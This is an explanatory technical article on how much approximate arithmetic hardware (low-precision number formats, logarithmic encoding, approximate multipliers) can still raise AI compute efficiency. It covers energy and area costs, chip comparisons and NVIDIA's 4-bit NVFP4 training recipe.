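# How much approximate arithmetic hardware can still improve AI compute efficiency

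## What approximate arithmetic is and how its gain is measured

Approximate arithmetic hardware gives up some exactness to save energy, chip area or time. It may store numbers in fewer bits, encode them so that they are easy to multiply, or multiply them with circuits that return slightly wrong products. Neural networks suit it unusually well because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and small errors in these operations usually change the final output very little.

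AI chips already rely heavily on approximate arithmetic. *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles* (Patel, 2024) cites an estimate by the chip designer NVIDIA that single-chip speed rose 1,000-fold over ten years, with lower-precision number formats contributing a factor of up to 16 and better manufacturing a factor of about 2.5. The headroom is the factor by which useful AI work per dollar or per joule could still rise, measured against a stated chip, format and task.

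### From a neural network to one multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers learned in training), adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The multiplying and adding together are called a dot product, and they account for nearly all the computation.

To compute the dot product of the inputs 1.5, −2 and 0.75 with the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −1.2, the hardware first sets a register called the accumulator to zero. It multiplies 1.5 by 0.8 and adds the result, 1.2, to the accumulator. It then adds −2 × 0.3, which leaves 0.6, and 0.75 × −1.2, which leaves −0.3. Each multiplication and the addition that follows it form one multiply-accumulate, which by convention counts as two operations, so this dot product takes six operations.

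Rounding the weights to the nearest quarter gives 0.75, 0.25 and −1.25. The three products are then off by 6%, 17% and 4%, but their sum is −0.3125, only 4% from the exact answer, because the errors partly cancel. This cancellation is luck with three terms, but it becomes more dependable with thousands if the errors are independent. Errors that are all in the same direction add up instead.

A layer handles many inputs and many neurons at once, so its dot products form a matrix multiplication. In one of Patel's examples, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 multiplies a 2,048 × 12,288 matrix by a 12,288 × 49,152 matrix. Each entry of the result is a dot product of length 12,288, so this single step in one layer takes about 1.2 trillion multiply-accumulates.

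### Training, prefill and decode

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate per token, so a model needs about 2 operations per parameter (roughly, per weight) for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. It needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the weights and one for the layer's inputs, and so costs another 4 operations. The total is the rule of thumb that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

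training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. For these, the rule uses only the active parameters, meaning those each token passes through. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but each token passes through 50 billion, the rule uses 50 billion.

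The rule leaves out the step of the attention mechanism that compares each token with the others in the text. This hardly matters for short texts. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, the omitted work equals all the other work once the number of tokens is eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, counts only half as much omitted work because each token is compared only with earlier ones, so the two amounts become equal at about 128,000 tokens.

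Running a trained model needs only the forward pass and has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Both phases need about the same computation per token in theory, but they use memory very differently. The chip research centre imec explains in *What is your GPU* that prefill uses each byte fetched from memory for many operations, while decode barely reuses it and so is limited by memory speed.

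### How a chip stores numbers

The simplest format is the integer. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has 256 bit patterns, which represent the whole numbers from −128 to 127. Fixed point uses the same circuits but multiplies each integer by an agreed scale. With a scale of 0.01, the stored integer 80 means 0.80. In both formats the values are evenly spaced, which is poorly suited to a network with many values near zero and a few very large ones.

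Floating point works like scientific notation. A number has a sign bit s, a stored exponent e and a mantissa m of k bits, and its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m/2^k)

where the bias is a constant that allows for negative exponents. The exponent sets the scale and the mantissa the precision. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits, and with them the range of FP32, but only 7 mantissa bits. FP8 comes in two versions, with 4 exponent and 3 mantissa bits or with 5 and 2.

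The weight 0.8 from the example is 1.6 × 2⁻¹. BF16 has 7 mantissa bits, and its nearest value is 0.8008. The nearest FP8 value is 0.8125 in one version and 0.75 in the other. FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns, so practical 4-bit formats add block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares a scale factor.

The accumulator usually has more bits than the inputs. A long dot product adds thousands of small products to a growing total, and in a low-precision format many of them would be lost to rounding.

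### Three kinds of approximation

The most common approach is quantization, which rounds numbers to fewer bits and then computes with circuits that are exact for those bits. The error enters when the numbers are stored. For example, an FP8 multiplier that receives 0.8125 and 1.5 produces their exact product, 1.21875, but both inputs differ slightly from the original values because they were rounded.

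The logarithmic number system changes what the bits mean by storing each number as a sign and a logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. For example, in base 2, 8 × 0.25 becomes 3 + (−2) = 1, which represents 2¹ = 2. The accumulate step becomes harder because the logarithm of a sum can't be found by simply adding logarithms. *Number Systems for Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Alsuhli, Sakellariou and colleagues, 2023) describes designs that approximate it with lookup tables or bit shifts.

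Approximate multipliers keep the number format unchanged but deliberately allow small errors in the product. They are attractive because multipliers use more hardware than any other part of a processing element, according to *Precision-Aware Variable Bit Processing Elements for Hardware-Efficient Systolic Array Designs* (2026). Binary multiplication, like long multiplication by hand, forms rows of partial products and adds up the columns. A bit in one of those rows is 1 only if two input bits are both 1, which happens one time in four for random inputs. Four such bits in a column are all 1 only once in 256 cases. The 8-bit design in *Low Power Approximate Multiplier Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) allows errors only for combinations that rare, which saves the logic needed to handle them correctly.

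These approaches can be combined, and there are others. *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) also includes computation reduction, in which the hardware skips some operations. That saving has little to do with the resources each remaining operation uses, so it needs its own estimate.

Using fewer bits per number saves memory traffic as well as arithmetic, and a logarithmic code also saves traffic if it is shorter than the format it replaces. An approximate multiplier doesn't reduce traffic, because its inputs are as large as before. It is also harder to test, because researchers without the chip must emulate its errors in software. Armeniakos and colleagues warn that retraining a network under such emulation can take unsustainably long.

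### Why a gain needs a baseline and a unit

A claim like "ten times more efficient" needs a stated baseline. Research on number formats commonly uses FP32, as Alsuhli and colleagues do, although large models moved to shorter formats long ago. The effect of the baseline is visible in the peak rates that NVIDIA publishes for the chips in its HGX servers, given here in PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second).

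| Chip | Peak FP4 rate (PFLOPS) | Gain over FP8 | Gain over BF16 | Gain over FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 9 | 2× | 4× | 120× |
| B300 | 13.5 | 3× | 6× | 180× |
| Rubin | 35 | 2× | 8.75× | 269× |

So 4-bit arithmetic on the same B200 is 120 times or twice as fast, depending on the baseline. Part of the larger gain comes from different circuits, because the low-precision formats run on Tensor Cores, which NVIDIA builds for matrix multiplication, while the plain FP32 rate is for the chip's general-purpose units. Rubin can also emulate FP32 matrix multiplication on its Tensor Cores at 0.4 PFLOPS, and against that rate its speedup falls from a factor of 269 to about 88.

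The ratios between peak rates also depend on design choices, not just the number of bits. Rubin's INT8 rate is one sixteenth of its BF16 rate, even though INT8 numbers are half as long, because NVIDIA chose to devote little chip area to INT8 in that generation.

Comparisons can also mislead by mixing sparse and dense rates. The rates in the table are dense, meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Vendors often quote sparse rates, typically twice as high, which assume that many weights are zero and that the chip skips them. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the H100, NVIDIA's 2022 chip, a 59-fold gain from INT8 over FP32, but the rates in Epoch AI's own table imply about 30-fold. A sparse rate in the first figure would explain the gap. When NVIDIA claims that a Rubin server has ten times the token throughput of a B200 server, it is comparing sparse FP4 on the new machine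 with dense FP4 on the old one.

The size of a gain also depends on whether it is measured per chip, per joule or per dollar. The B300 chip performs 1.5 times as many FP4 operations per second as the B200, but it draws 1,400 watts against 1,200, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, so the gain per joule is closer to 1.3. For whole systems, the power figure has to include processors, networking and cooling fans. An eight-chip B200 server uses up to about 14.3 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2026), which works out to roughly 5 trillion dense FP4 operations per joule at peak. Gains per dollar can differ again, because a circuit that saves energy but no chip area lowers the electricity bill without changing the price of the chip.

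A baseline should also specify the task. NVIDIA projects that its Vera Rubin racks will need a quarter as many chips for training as the previous generation, and will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt when running a model. Both projections are for selected models and combine the effects of more efficient arithmetic with those of faster memory and networking, so neither isolates the arithmetic's contribution.

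### From cheaper arithmetic to a faster system

To isolate that contribution, split the job into the part that shrinks when arithmetic gets cheaper and the part that does not. Let f be the arithmetic share, the fraction of run time that shrinks, and let r be the factor by which arithmetic gets cheaper. Then

gain of the whole system = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/r)

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a computer program. Suppose arithmetic takes 60% of the run time and becomes four times as fast. The new run time is 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 of the old, a gain of about 1.8 times. Even if arithmetic took no time, the gain could not exceed 1/0.4 = 2.5 times.

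A 60% share is realistic for at least one well-studied case. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues timed the training of a layer of BERT, an early language model, on NVIDIA's V100. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the run time. The rest of the time went to steps that involve little arithmetic and a lot of waiting for memory. Estimating f from the operation count would have put it near 1 and badly overstated the gain.

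That measurement is old. Software now merges many of the minor steps, which tends to raise arithmetic's share of the total, but hardware changes have tended to lower it. From the V100 to the B200, 16-bit matrix throughput rose 18-fold and memory bandwidth about 9-fold, by the figures in Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues' *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024). Each improvement in arithmetic efficiency tends to shrink the share that the next one can reduce.

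Faster arithmetic helps least during decode, and gains almost nothing when the chip serves a single user. A B200 can perform about 560 FP8 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, but with one user it performs only two for each one-byte weight, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users together helps because they share the weights, but the chip must still read a separate cache of earlier tokens for each user.

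The formula also works for energy, with a different f. Armeniakos and colleagues cite earlier findings that external memory takes 30% to 80% of the energy in neural-network accelerators. That leaves at most 20% to 70% for arithmetic, which limits the gain to a factor of between 1.25 and about 3.3. The formula assumes that the non-arithmetic part stays fixed. This is reasonable for an approximate multiplier but too pessimistic for shorter formats, which also cut memory traffic and so need a separate term for it.

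An estimate of the headroom then goes through these steps:

1. Fix the baseline: a chip, the format it already uses, a task and a unit.
2. Price one multiply-accumulate in the old and the new arithmetic, accumulator included. The ratio is r.
3. Measure how much accuracy the model loses with the new arithmetic.
4. Convert that loss into the extra compute needed to make it up.
5. Apply the arithmetic share for the task, then divide by the extra compute. In the example above, a need for 10% more compute would cut the gain from 1.8 to about 1.65.
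6. Use the result, for instance in a forecast of AI compute or in checking a legal threshold that counts operations.

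## What one operation costs in energy and chip area

Most estimates of the resources arithmetic uses go back to a table that Mark Horowitz of Stanford University presented in 2014. Its energy figures are for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, already old at the time. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, listed chip areas alongside them in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

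| Operation (45 nm) | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point add | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 32-bit read from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
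| 32-bit read from external memory (DRAM) | 640 | – |

A multiply-accumulate uses the energy of one multiplication plus one addition at the accumulator's width. That is 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ when both are in 32-bit floating point, 2.0 pJ with 16-bit floating-point inputs and a 32-bit floating-point accumulator, and 0.3 pJ with 8-bit integer inputs and a 32-bit integer accumulator. Moving to 8-bit integers therefore cuts energy 15-fold from the old FP32 baseline, but less than sevenfold from 16-bit inputs.

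These figures don't include fetching the numbers from memory. One 32-bit read from external memory uses as much energy as about 170 FP32 multiplications, so when a chip uses each fetched number only a few times, nearly all its energy goes to fetching.

Newer chips use less energy per operation, but the proportions have barely changed, so Horowitz's table is still a fair guide to ratios, though not to absolute energies. In another talk, *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Dally said that an addition uses about 1 femtojoule (fJ, a thousandth of a picojoule) per bit, a read from a small on-chip memory 50 fJ per bit, and a DRAM access about 5 pJ per bit. Horowitz's figures work out to 3 fJ, 156 fJ and 20 pJ per bit. All three fell by a factor of three or four, and reading a bit from DRAM still takes thousands of times as much energy as adding it.

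Measurements on a real GPU are somewhat higher than Dally's round numbers. In *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024) ran small test programs on NVIDIA's A100 that did little except read memory, and divided the extra energy by the number of reads. They found that reading one bit takes 0.3 pJ from the on-chip memory that uses the least energy, 1.4 pJ from the large shared cache and 8.2 pJ from external memory. They designed the method to give lower bounds.

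### Why a multiplier grows with the square of its width

To multiply two n-bit numbers, a multiplier first multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, which takes n² small logic gates. The results form n rows, each shifted one place from the last, and adding them takes roughly another n² one-bit adders. Adding two n-bit numbers takes only n one-bit adders, and registers and wires also grow in proportion to n. Doubling the width therefore makes a multiplier about four times as large, but adders, registers and wires only about twice as large.

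The 45 nm figures fit this scaling well. Going from 8 to 32 bits quadruples the width, so a multiplier's area and energy should grow 16-fold and an adder's fourfold. The integer multiplier's area grows 12-fold and its energy nearly 16-fold, while the adder's area grows 3.8-fold and its energy 3.3-fold.

In floating point, only the mantissas go through the multiplier, because the exponents are added. The multiplier also handles the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so a format with k mantissa bits needs a multiplier k + 1 bits wide. That is 11 bits for the 16-bit format in the table and 24 bits for FP32. If area grew with the square of this width, FP32 multiplication would take (24/11)² = 4.8 times as much area as 16-bit multiplication, which is close to the actual ratio of 4.7. The energy ratio is lower, at 3.4.

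By the same count, BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, FP8 with three mantissa bits needs 16, and FP4 with one mantissa bit needs 4. Each step cuts the number of products to a quarter, but the first removes 48 and the second only 12. Once the multiplier is that small, the cost of an operation depends mainly on the circuits around it.

The accumulator is the nearest of these, and it hardly shrinks. Floating-point addition takes a lot of energy and area because the hardware has to shift one number until the exponents match, add, and then shift the result back into standard form. In the 45 nm table, a 32-bit floating-point adder takes 2.5 times the area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier. If each 16-bit multiplier had its own 32-bit adder, a multiplier that used no energy or area would cut the energy of the pair by a factor of 2.2 and the area by a factor of only 1.4.

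Designers get around this by summing many products before adding the result to the accumulator. NVIDIA's test chip for 4-bit arithmetic adds 64 products at once. Each product of two 4-bit numbers has 8 bits, the sum of 64 of them needs 14, and multiplying by a scale factor brings that to 22, which fits in a 24-bit accumulator. In its 8-bit mode, the chip adds 32 products of 16 bits each and needs 21 bits for the sum. It uses a 24-bit accumulator in this mode too, so halving the input width doesn't make the accumulator narrower. Google's AI chips, the TPUs, similarly take BF16 inputs, which saves multiplier hardware, but keep every bit of the product and accumulate in FP32 (Jouppi, 2025, *Architectures for the AI Era*).

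### What surrounds the multiplier

A processor also spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting its inputs. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction for a GPU in the 45 nm process, however much arithmetic the instruction does. The overhead per arithmetic operation therefore falls as each instruction does more arithmetic.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as share of total | Energy gain if arithmetic were free |
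|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 95% | 1.05× |
| Four-element dot product | 6 | 83% | 1.2× |
| 16-bit matrix multiply | 110 | 21% | 4.7× |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiply | 160 | 16% | 6.3× |

Dally gives these overheads as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic and the last two are percentages of the total, so the range exaggerates the improvement, though it is still large. More efficient multipliers could have saved almost nothing when GPUs issued one multiplication at a time, and became worthwhile only with matrix instructions.

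Google's TPUs get the same effect from a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Jouppi reports that the grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead energy per operation to less than a tenth.

Once the energy used for instructions is excluded, most of the rest goes to holding and moving data. *MAGNet* (Venkatesan, Shao and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for generating accelerator designs and reports an energy breakdown for one processing element with 8-bit inputs and 24-bit running totals. The buffer for the totals took 55% of the energy in a version that keeps weights in place and moves the totals, while the weight buffer took 54% in a version that does the reverse. The datapath, meaning the circuits that do the arithmetic, took 29% in both. By the gain formula, arithmetic that used no energy would make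 the element 1/0.71 = 1.4 times as efficient. Including external memory, which the breakdown omits, would lower that limit. Designs that reuse both weights and totals would raise it, because their buffers use less energy.

Dally's 2023 slides contain another breakdown with six components, the largest of which takes 47%. It is unclear which component that is, because the text of the slides lists the labels and the percentages separately. If the two lists are in the same order, data movement takes 47% and the datapath, which does the arithmetic, takes 8%. Eliminating the datapath's share would then bring a gain of only 1.09 times. If the datapath takes 47%, the gain would be 1.9 times. The MAGNet figure of 1.4 times lies between the two and comes with clear labels, so it is the safer number for a small accelerator.

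Arithmetic can account for an even smaller share of the energy used by a complete GPU. Delestrac and colleagues measured the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the A100 under four software settings. About 40% of the energy was static, meaning that the GPU would have used it over the same time without doing any work. Data movement used at least 60% to 84% of the rest in three of the settings and 29% in the fourth. That leaves at most 10% to 24% of the total for arithmetic in those three settings and about 43% in the fourth. Even if arithmetic had used no energy, efficiency would have improved by a factor of at most 1.1 to 1.3 in the three settings and 1.7 in the fourth.

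Those ceilings hold only if the run time stays the same. When arithmetic is the bottleneck, more efficient arithmetic also shortens the run and saves static energy. ResNet-50 also differs from a language model, which spends more of its time on large matrix multiplications. The static share seems fairly typical, since *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of about 40% for most of the programs it tested on the older V100, and about 80% for a type of small network that leaves much of the GPU idle.

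### Fewer bits or a cheaper multiplier

Shorter numbers save on both data movement and arithmetic, while an approximate multiplier saves only on arithmetic. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the storage, wires and memory traffic and cuts the multiplier to a quarter of its size. Dally describes the savings as linear for data movement and quadratic for arithmetic.

Moving a number across a chip can take more energy than multiplying it. Dally puts the energy for moving data at about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, so moving an 8-bit number one millimetre takes 0.8 pJ, four times the energy of multiplying it in the 45 nm process. A 48 mm round trip across a large GPU takes nearly as much energy per bit as the DRAM access.

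Suppose a processing element uses 100 units of energy, split as in the MAGNet breakdown into 29 for arithmetic and 71 for buffers. An approximate multiplier that halves the arithmetic energy lowers the total to 85.5, a 1.17-fold gain in efficiency. Eliminating the arithmetic energy entirely would raise the gain to only 1.4-fold. Halving the width of every number would save more because it also reduces buffer energy. Arithmetic would fall to about 7 units and buffers to about 36, a 2.3-fold gain.

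In practice, the gain from halving the width was smaller, probably because the running totals stay wide. Venkatesan and colleagues cut the energy per operation on ResNet-50 from 69 to 40 fJ, a gain of 1.7 times, by going from 8-bit to 4-bit inputs. That is still a larger gain than their simpler breakdown would predict for an 8-bit multiplier that used no energy. Operations per second per square millimetre rose only 1.3-fold, so a buyer would benefit less on the price of the chip than on the electricity bill.

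### Two chips as a test

IBM's RaPiD chip allows a direct comparison of number formats because it runs several of them on the same silicon. *RaPiD* (Venkataramani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes the chip as a four-core accelerator made in a 7 nm process. Its peak efficiency is 1.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) in 16-bit floating point, 3.5 TOPS/W in 8-bit floating point (FP8) and 16.5 TOPS/W with 4-bit integers (INT4). One TOPS/W equals one trillion operations per joule.

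NVIDIA's 4-bit test chip, made in a 5 nm process, reached 95.6 TOPS/W. Both chips can multiply 4-bit integers, but their results differ nearly sixfold. They differ in voltage, manufacturing process, memory size and flexibility, which together affect efficiency more than the number format does. Ratios within a single design are much better evidence of how the arithmetic affects efficiency.

| Design | Change of format | Multiplier shrinks by (square rule) | Gain in operations per joule |
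|---|---|---|---|
| MAGNet | 8-bit to 4-bit integer | 4× | 1.7× |
| NVIDIA test chip | 8-bit to 4-bit integer | 4× | 2.4× |
| RAPID | 16-bit to 8-bit floating point | 6× | 1.9× |
| RAPID | 16-bit floating point to 4-bit integer | 6× | 9.2× |

The first three rows all fall far short of the square rule. RAPID does so because its FP8 mode shares hardware with its 16-bit mode, and the two paths merge at the adder, since both deliver 16-bit results. IBM's engineers fitted two FP8 multiplications into the space and power of one 16-bit multiplication, which only doubles the efficiency.

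Fewer bits explain only part of RAPID's unusually large INT4 gain. The chip's FP8 mode already uses 4-bit multipliers, because three mantissa bits plus the leading 1 make four. INT4 multipliers are no narrower, yet INT4 performs 4.7 times as many operations per joule as FP8. Some of that gain comes from moving half as much data. Much of the rest probably comes from using a separate integer circuit, which avoids floating point's exponents and shifting and only has to run trained models. That circuit drew 30% of the power of the floating-point one, so the engineers could double the number of INT4 units, which added about 16% to the area. Moving from FP8 to FP4 would probably bring a smaller gain, because FP4 keeps the exponents.

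Peak figures also overstate what whole networks gain. Venkataramani and colleagues estimated results for eleven networks, processing one input at a time, with a performance model that matched the chip's measurements to within 1%. Average efficiency was 3.16 TOPS/W in FP8 and 7 TOPS/W in INT4. These are 1.6 and 3.6 times the 16-bit result, compared with 1.9 and 9.2 times at peak. The average speedups were 1.55 and 2.8 times. Some steps, such as the first and last layers and the functions between layers, stay in 16 bits to protect accuracy, and they take up a growing share of the time as the rest gets faster.

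The test chip kept more of its advantage. On the language model BERT-Base, it completed about 1,700 inferences per second per watt in 4-bit mode and 745 in 8-bit mode. This 2.3-fold gain is almost the same as at peak. Block scaling, which gives each group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, made this possible and added only 0.8% to the chip's energy use.

### Why the test chip looks so far ahead of a GPU

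Dally's slides list the H100 at 9 TOPS/W for 8-bit arithmetic, so the test chip seems to be about ten times as efficient. But the H100 figure doesn't match the other numbers on the same slide. A dense rate of 2 PFLOPS at 700 watts works out to 2.9 TOPS/W, and the sparse rate gives 5.7. Compared with the dense figure, the test chip would be 33 times as efficient. Better arithmetic could close very little of that gap.

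Some of it comes from the number format, because the test chip's record is for 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers at the same voltage, the chip reaches 39.1 TOPS/W.

Voltage accounts for another large part. The energy of switching a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, and the chip set its record at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Circuits are slow at such low voltages. At its lowest clock speed of 152 megahertz, the chip performs about 0.3 trillion operations per second, so matching one H100 would take some 6,400 copies. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) also reports 38.7 TOPS/W on BERT-Base at a more ordinary 0.67 volts. The square law alone predicts about 45 TOPS/W. An earlier paper, *A 17–95.6 TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator*, gives the chip's full range of efficiency.

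The record run also used less energy because half of its input values were zeros, and multiplying by zero switches few transistors.

With 8-bit numbers at 0.67 volts, the test chip's inference rates on a real model imply about 17 TOPS/W, roughly six times the H100's dense peak. The remaining gap partly reflects everything that a data-centre chip needs and a test chip can do without. The test chip has an area of 0.153 square millimetres and 141 kilobytes of memory, and its figures include no large external memory. The H100 in Dally's slides has 94 gigabytes, which it can read at 3.4 terabytes per second. At 5 pJ per bit, reading at that rate alone takes about 136 watts, a fifth of the chip's power budget.

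## Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

The savings from shorter numbers are useful only if the model still learns well. Training is demanding because rounding errors enter at every step and can build up over a long run. In each step, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and the training software computes the loss, a measure of how poor the predictions were. The software then computes each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these moves.

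Researchers usually judge low-precision training by its loss gap, the relative difference in loss from a higher-precision run. If the higher-precision run ends at a loss of 2.00 and the low-precision run at 2.02, the gap is 1%. Even a gap this small matters because closing it takes extra training compute.

### The 8-bit and 4-bit formats

FP8 training is already widespread, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The FP8 version with 3 mantissa bits can only represent magnitudes up to 448, so the software scales numbers to fit. NVIDIA's FP8 recipe uses one scale factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for each row of 128 gradients or activations (the values that pass from layer to layer).

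Four-bit numbers need finer scaling than 8-bit numbers because they can represent fewer values. An FP4 number has a sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so its magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. MXFP4, an open industry standard that both NVIDIA and AMD support, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale factor, which must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, gives each block of 16 numbers an FP8 scale factor, which can lie between powers of two. Since FP8 has a limited range, NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale factor for the whole matrix. With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4 + 8/16 = 4.5.

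Encoding a block takes four steps in either format:

1. Find the largest magnitude in the block.
2. Divide it by 6, the largest FP4 value, to get the ideal scale.
3. Round that scale to one the format can store.
4. Divide every number by the stored scale and round the result to the nearest FP4 value.

Multiplying by the scale recovers an approximation of the original number.

Suppose a block contains 1.2 and its largest number, ignoring sign, is 3.3. The ideal scale is 3.3/6 = 0.55. MXFP4 has to use 0.5 or 1, and NVIDIA rounds up to 1, so 1.2 becomes 1. If the scale for the whole matrix is 1, NVFP4 can use 0.5625, the FP8 value nearest to 0.55. Then 1.2/0.5625 = 2.13, which rounds to 2, so 1.2 becomes 2 × 0.5625 = 1.125.

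If an outlier of 33 replaces 3.3, the ideal scale rises to 5.5, which FP8 can store exactly and MXFP4 rounds up to 8. Dividing 1.2 by either scale gives a number closer to 0 than to 0.5, so it rounds to 0.

| Original number | MXFP4 (scale 1) | NVFP4 (scale 0.5625) | MXFP4 with outlier (scale 8) | NVFP4 with outlier (scale 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1 | −0.844 | 0 | 0 |
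| 1.2 | 1 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 2.25 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 3.3, or 33 as outlier | 3 | 3.375 | 32 | 33 |

Rounding barely changes the outlier but turns three of its four neighbours into zeros. NVFP4 doesn't prevent this, but its smaller blocks limit the effect to 15 neighbours instead of 31.

Even without the outlier, the MXFP4 block never uses the values 4 and 6, because its scale is almost twice as large as it should be. Rounding the scale down to 0.5 would have improved two of the five numbers and made none worse. But in a block with a maximum of 5.9, rounding down to 0.5 would clip that number to 3 (6 × 0.5). NVIDIA rounds up because such clipping had destabilised 8-bit training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) also rounds up for activations and gradients, but allows rounding down for weights when the clipping stays within a set limit.

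### NVIDIA's recipe and the failures it prevents

Linear layers multiply their inputs by a weight matrix. Switching all of them to NVFP4 without other changes made NVIDIA's test models diverge early, with the loss going up instead of down. The company's 2025 recipe adds four safeguards.

One way to keep low-precision training stable is to leave the most sensitive layers in BF16. The last layers are the most sensitive because rounding causes larger errors in their weight gradients. In tests on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, training was stable with the last four blocks of layers in BF16, but not with the first four. For a 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the first two and the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, which came to 16% of the linear layers. A later test showed that the last four blocks would have been enough.

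The random Hadamard transform deals with outliers by mixing numbers before rounding. For four numbers, it adds and subtracts them in four different patterns and halves the results. This turns (10, 1, −1, 0) into (5, 4, 6, 5), which has no outlier. The dot product of two vectors stays the same if both go through the transform. For example, the dot product of (10, 1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) is 10. The transform turns the second vector into (2, 0, 0, 0), so the new dot product is 5 × 2, which is also 10.

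The transform needs randomness because, as that example shows, it can create an outlier from four equal numbers. Flipping the signs at randomly chosen positions in both vectors beforehand makes this unlikely. If the first sign is flipped, the transform turns (−1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, −1, −1, −1), which has no outlier. NVIDIA mixes 16 numbers at a time. On the 12-billion-parameter model, mixing 4 raised the loss and mixing 128 helped only slightly.

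NVIDIA applies the transform to only one of the three matrix multiplications that training needs for each linear layer, the one for the weight gradients. Using it in the other two, for the forward pass and for the gradients that go back to the previous layer, raised the loss of the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

Two-dimensional scaling gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. Without it, the forward pass groups weights along the rows of the matrix, and the backward pass groups them along the columns. A weight of 1.2 might share its row block with a maximum of 3.3 and its column block with an outlier of 33. According to the table above, the forward pass would round the weight to 1.125 and the backward pass would round it to 0, so the gradients would be computed for a different network from the one that made the predictions. NVIDIA therefore gives each 16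 × 16 tile of weights a single scale. An outlier can then affect the other 255 weights in its tile, but the researchers found that weights tolerate coarser scaling, probably because they can adapt to it during training.

Stochastic rounding preserves small gradients on average. Ordinary rounding turns a scaled gradient of 0.2 into 0 every time, so a weight that should move slowly in one direction never moves. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 40% of the time and into 0 the other 60%, for an average of 0.2. Each rounded number is noisier, but the errors cancel over many steps. NVIDIA uses the method only for gradients, because the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when the researchers applied it to weights or activations.

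To check that the 12-billion-parameter model needed all these safeguards, NVIDIA resumed its training several times from the 3.43-trillion-token point, each time weakening or removing one. Removing stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transform or two-dimensional scaling increased the loss.

### What stays in 16 or 32 bits

In "4-bit training", only the inputs to most of the matrix multiplications are 4-bit numbers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the formats that NVIDIA used for different layers of a later model, and the 2025 recipe covers most of what that list leaves out.

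| Part | Format | Reason or role |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | Keeps training stable |
| Linear layers around attention | BF16 | The model has few attention layers, so accuracy matters more than speed |
| Attention's comparisons between tokens | BF16 or FP32 | Numerical stability |
| Embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers | BF16 | Numerical stability |
| Output projections of the Mamba layers | MXFP8 | NVFP4 rounded too many values to zero in smaller tests |
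| Master weights and optimizer state | FP32 | Small updates must not disappear |
| Weight gradients | FP32 | The software adds them up across batches and chips |
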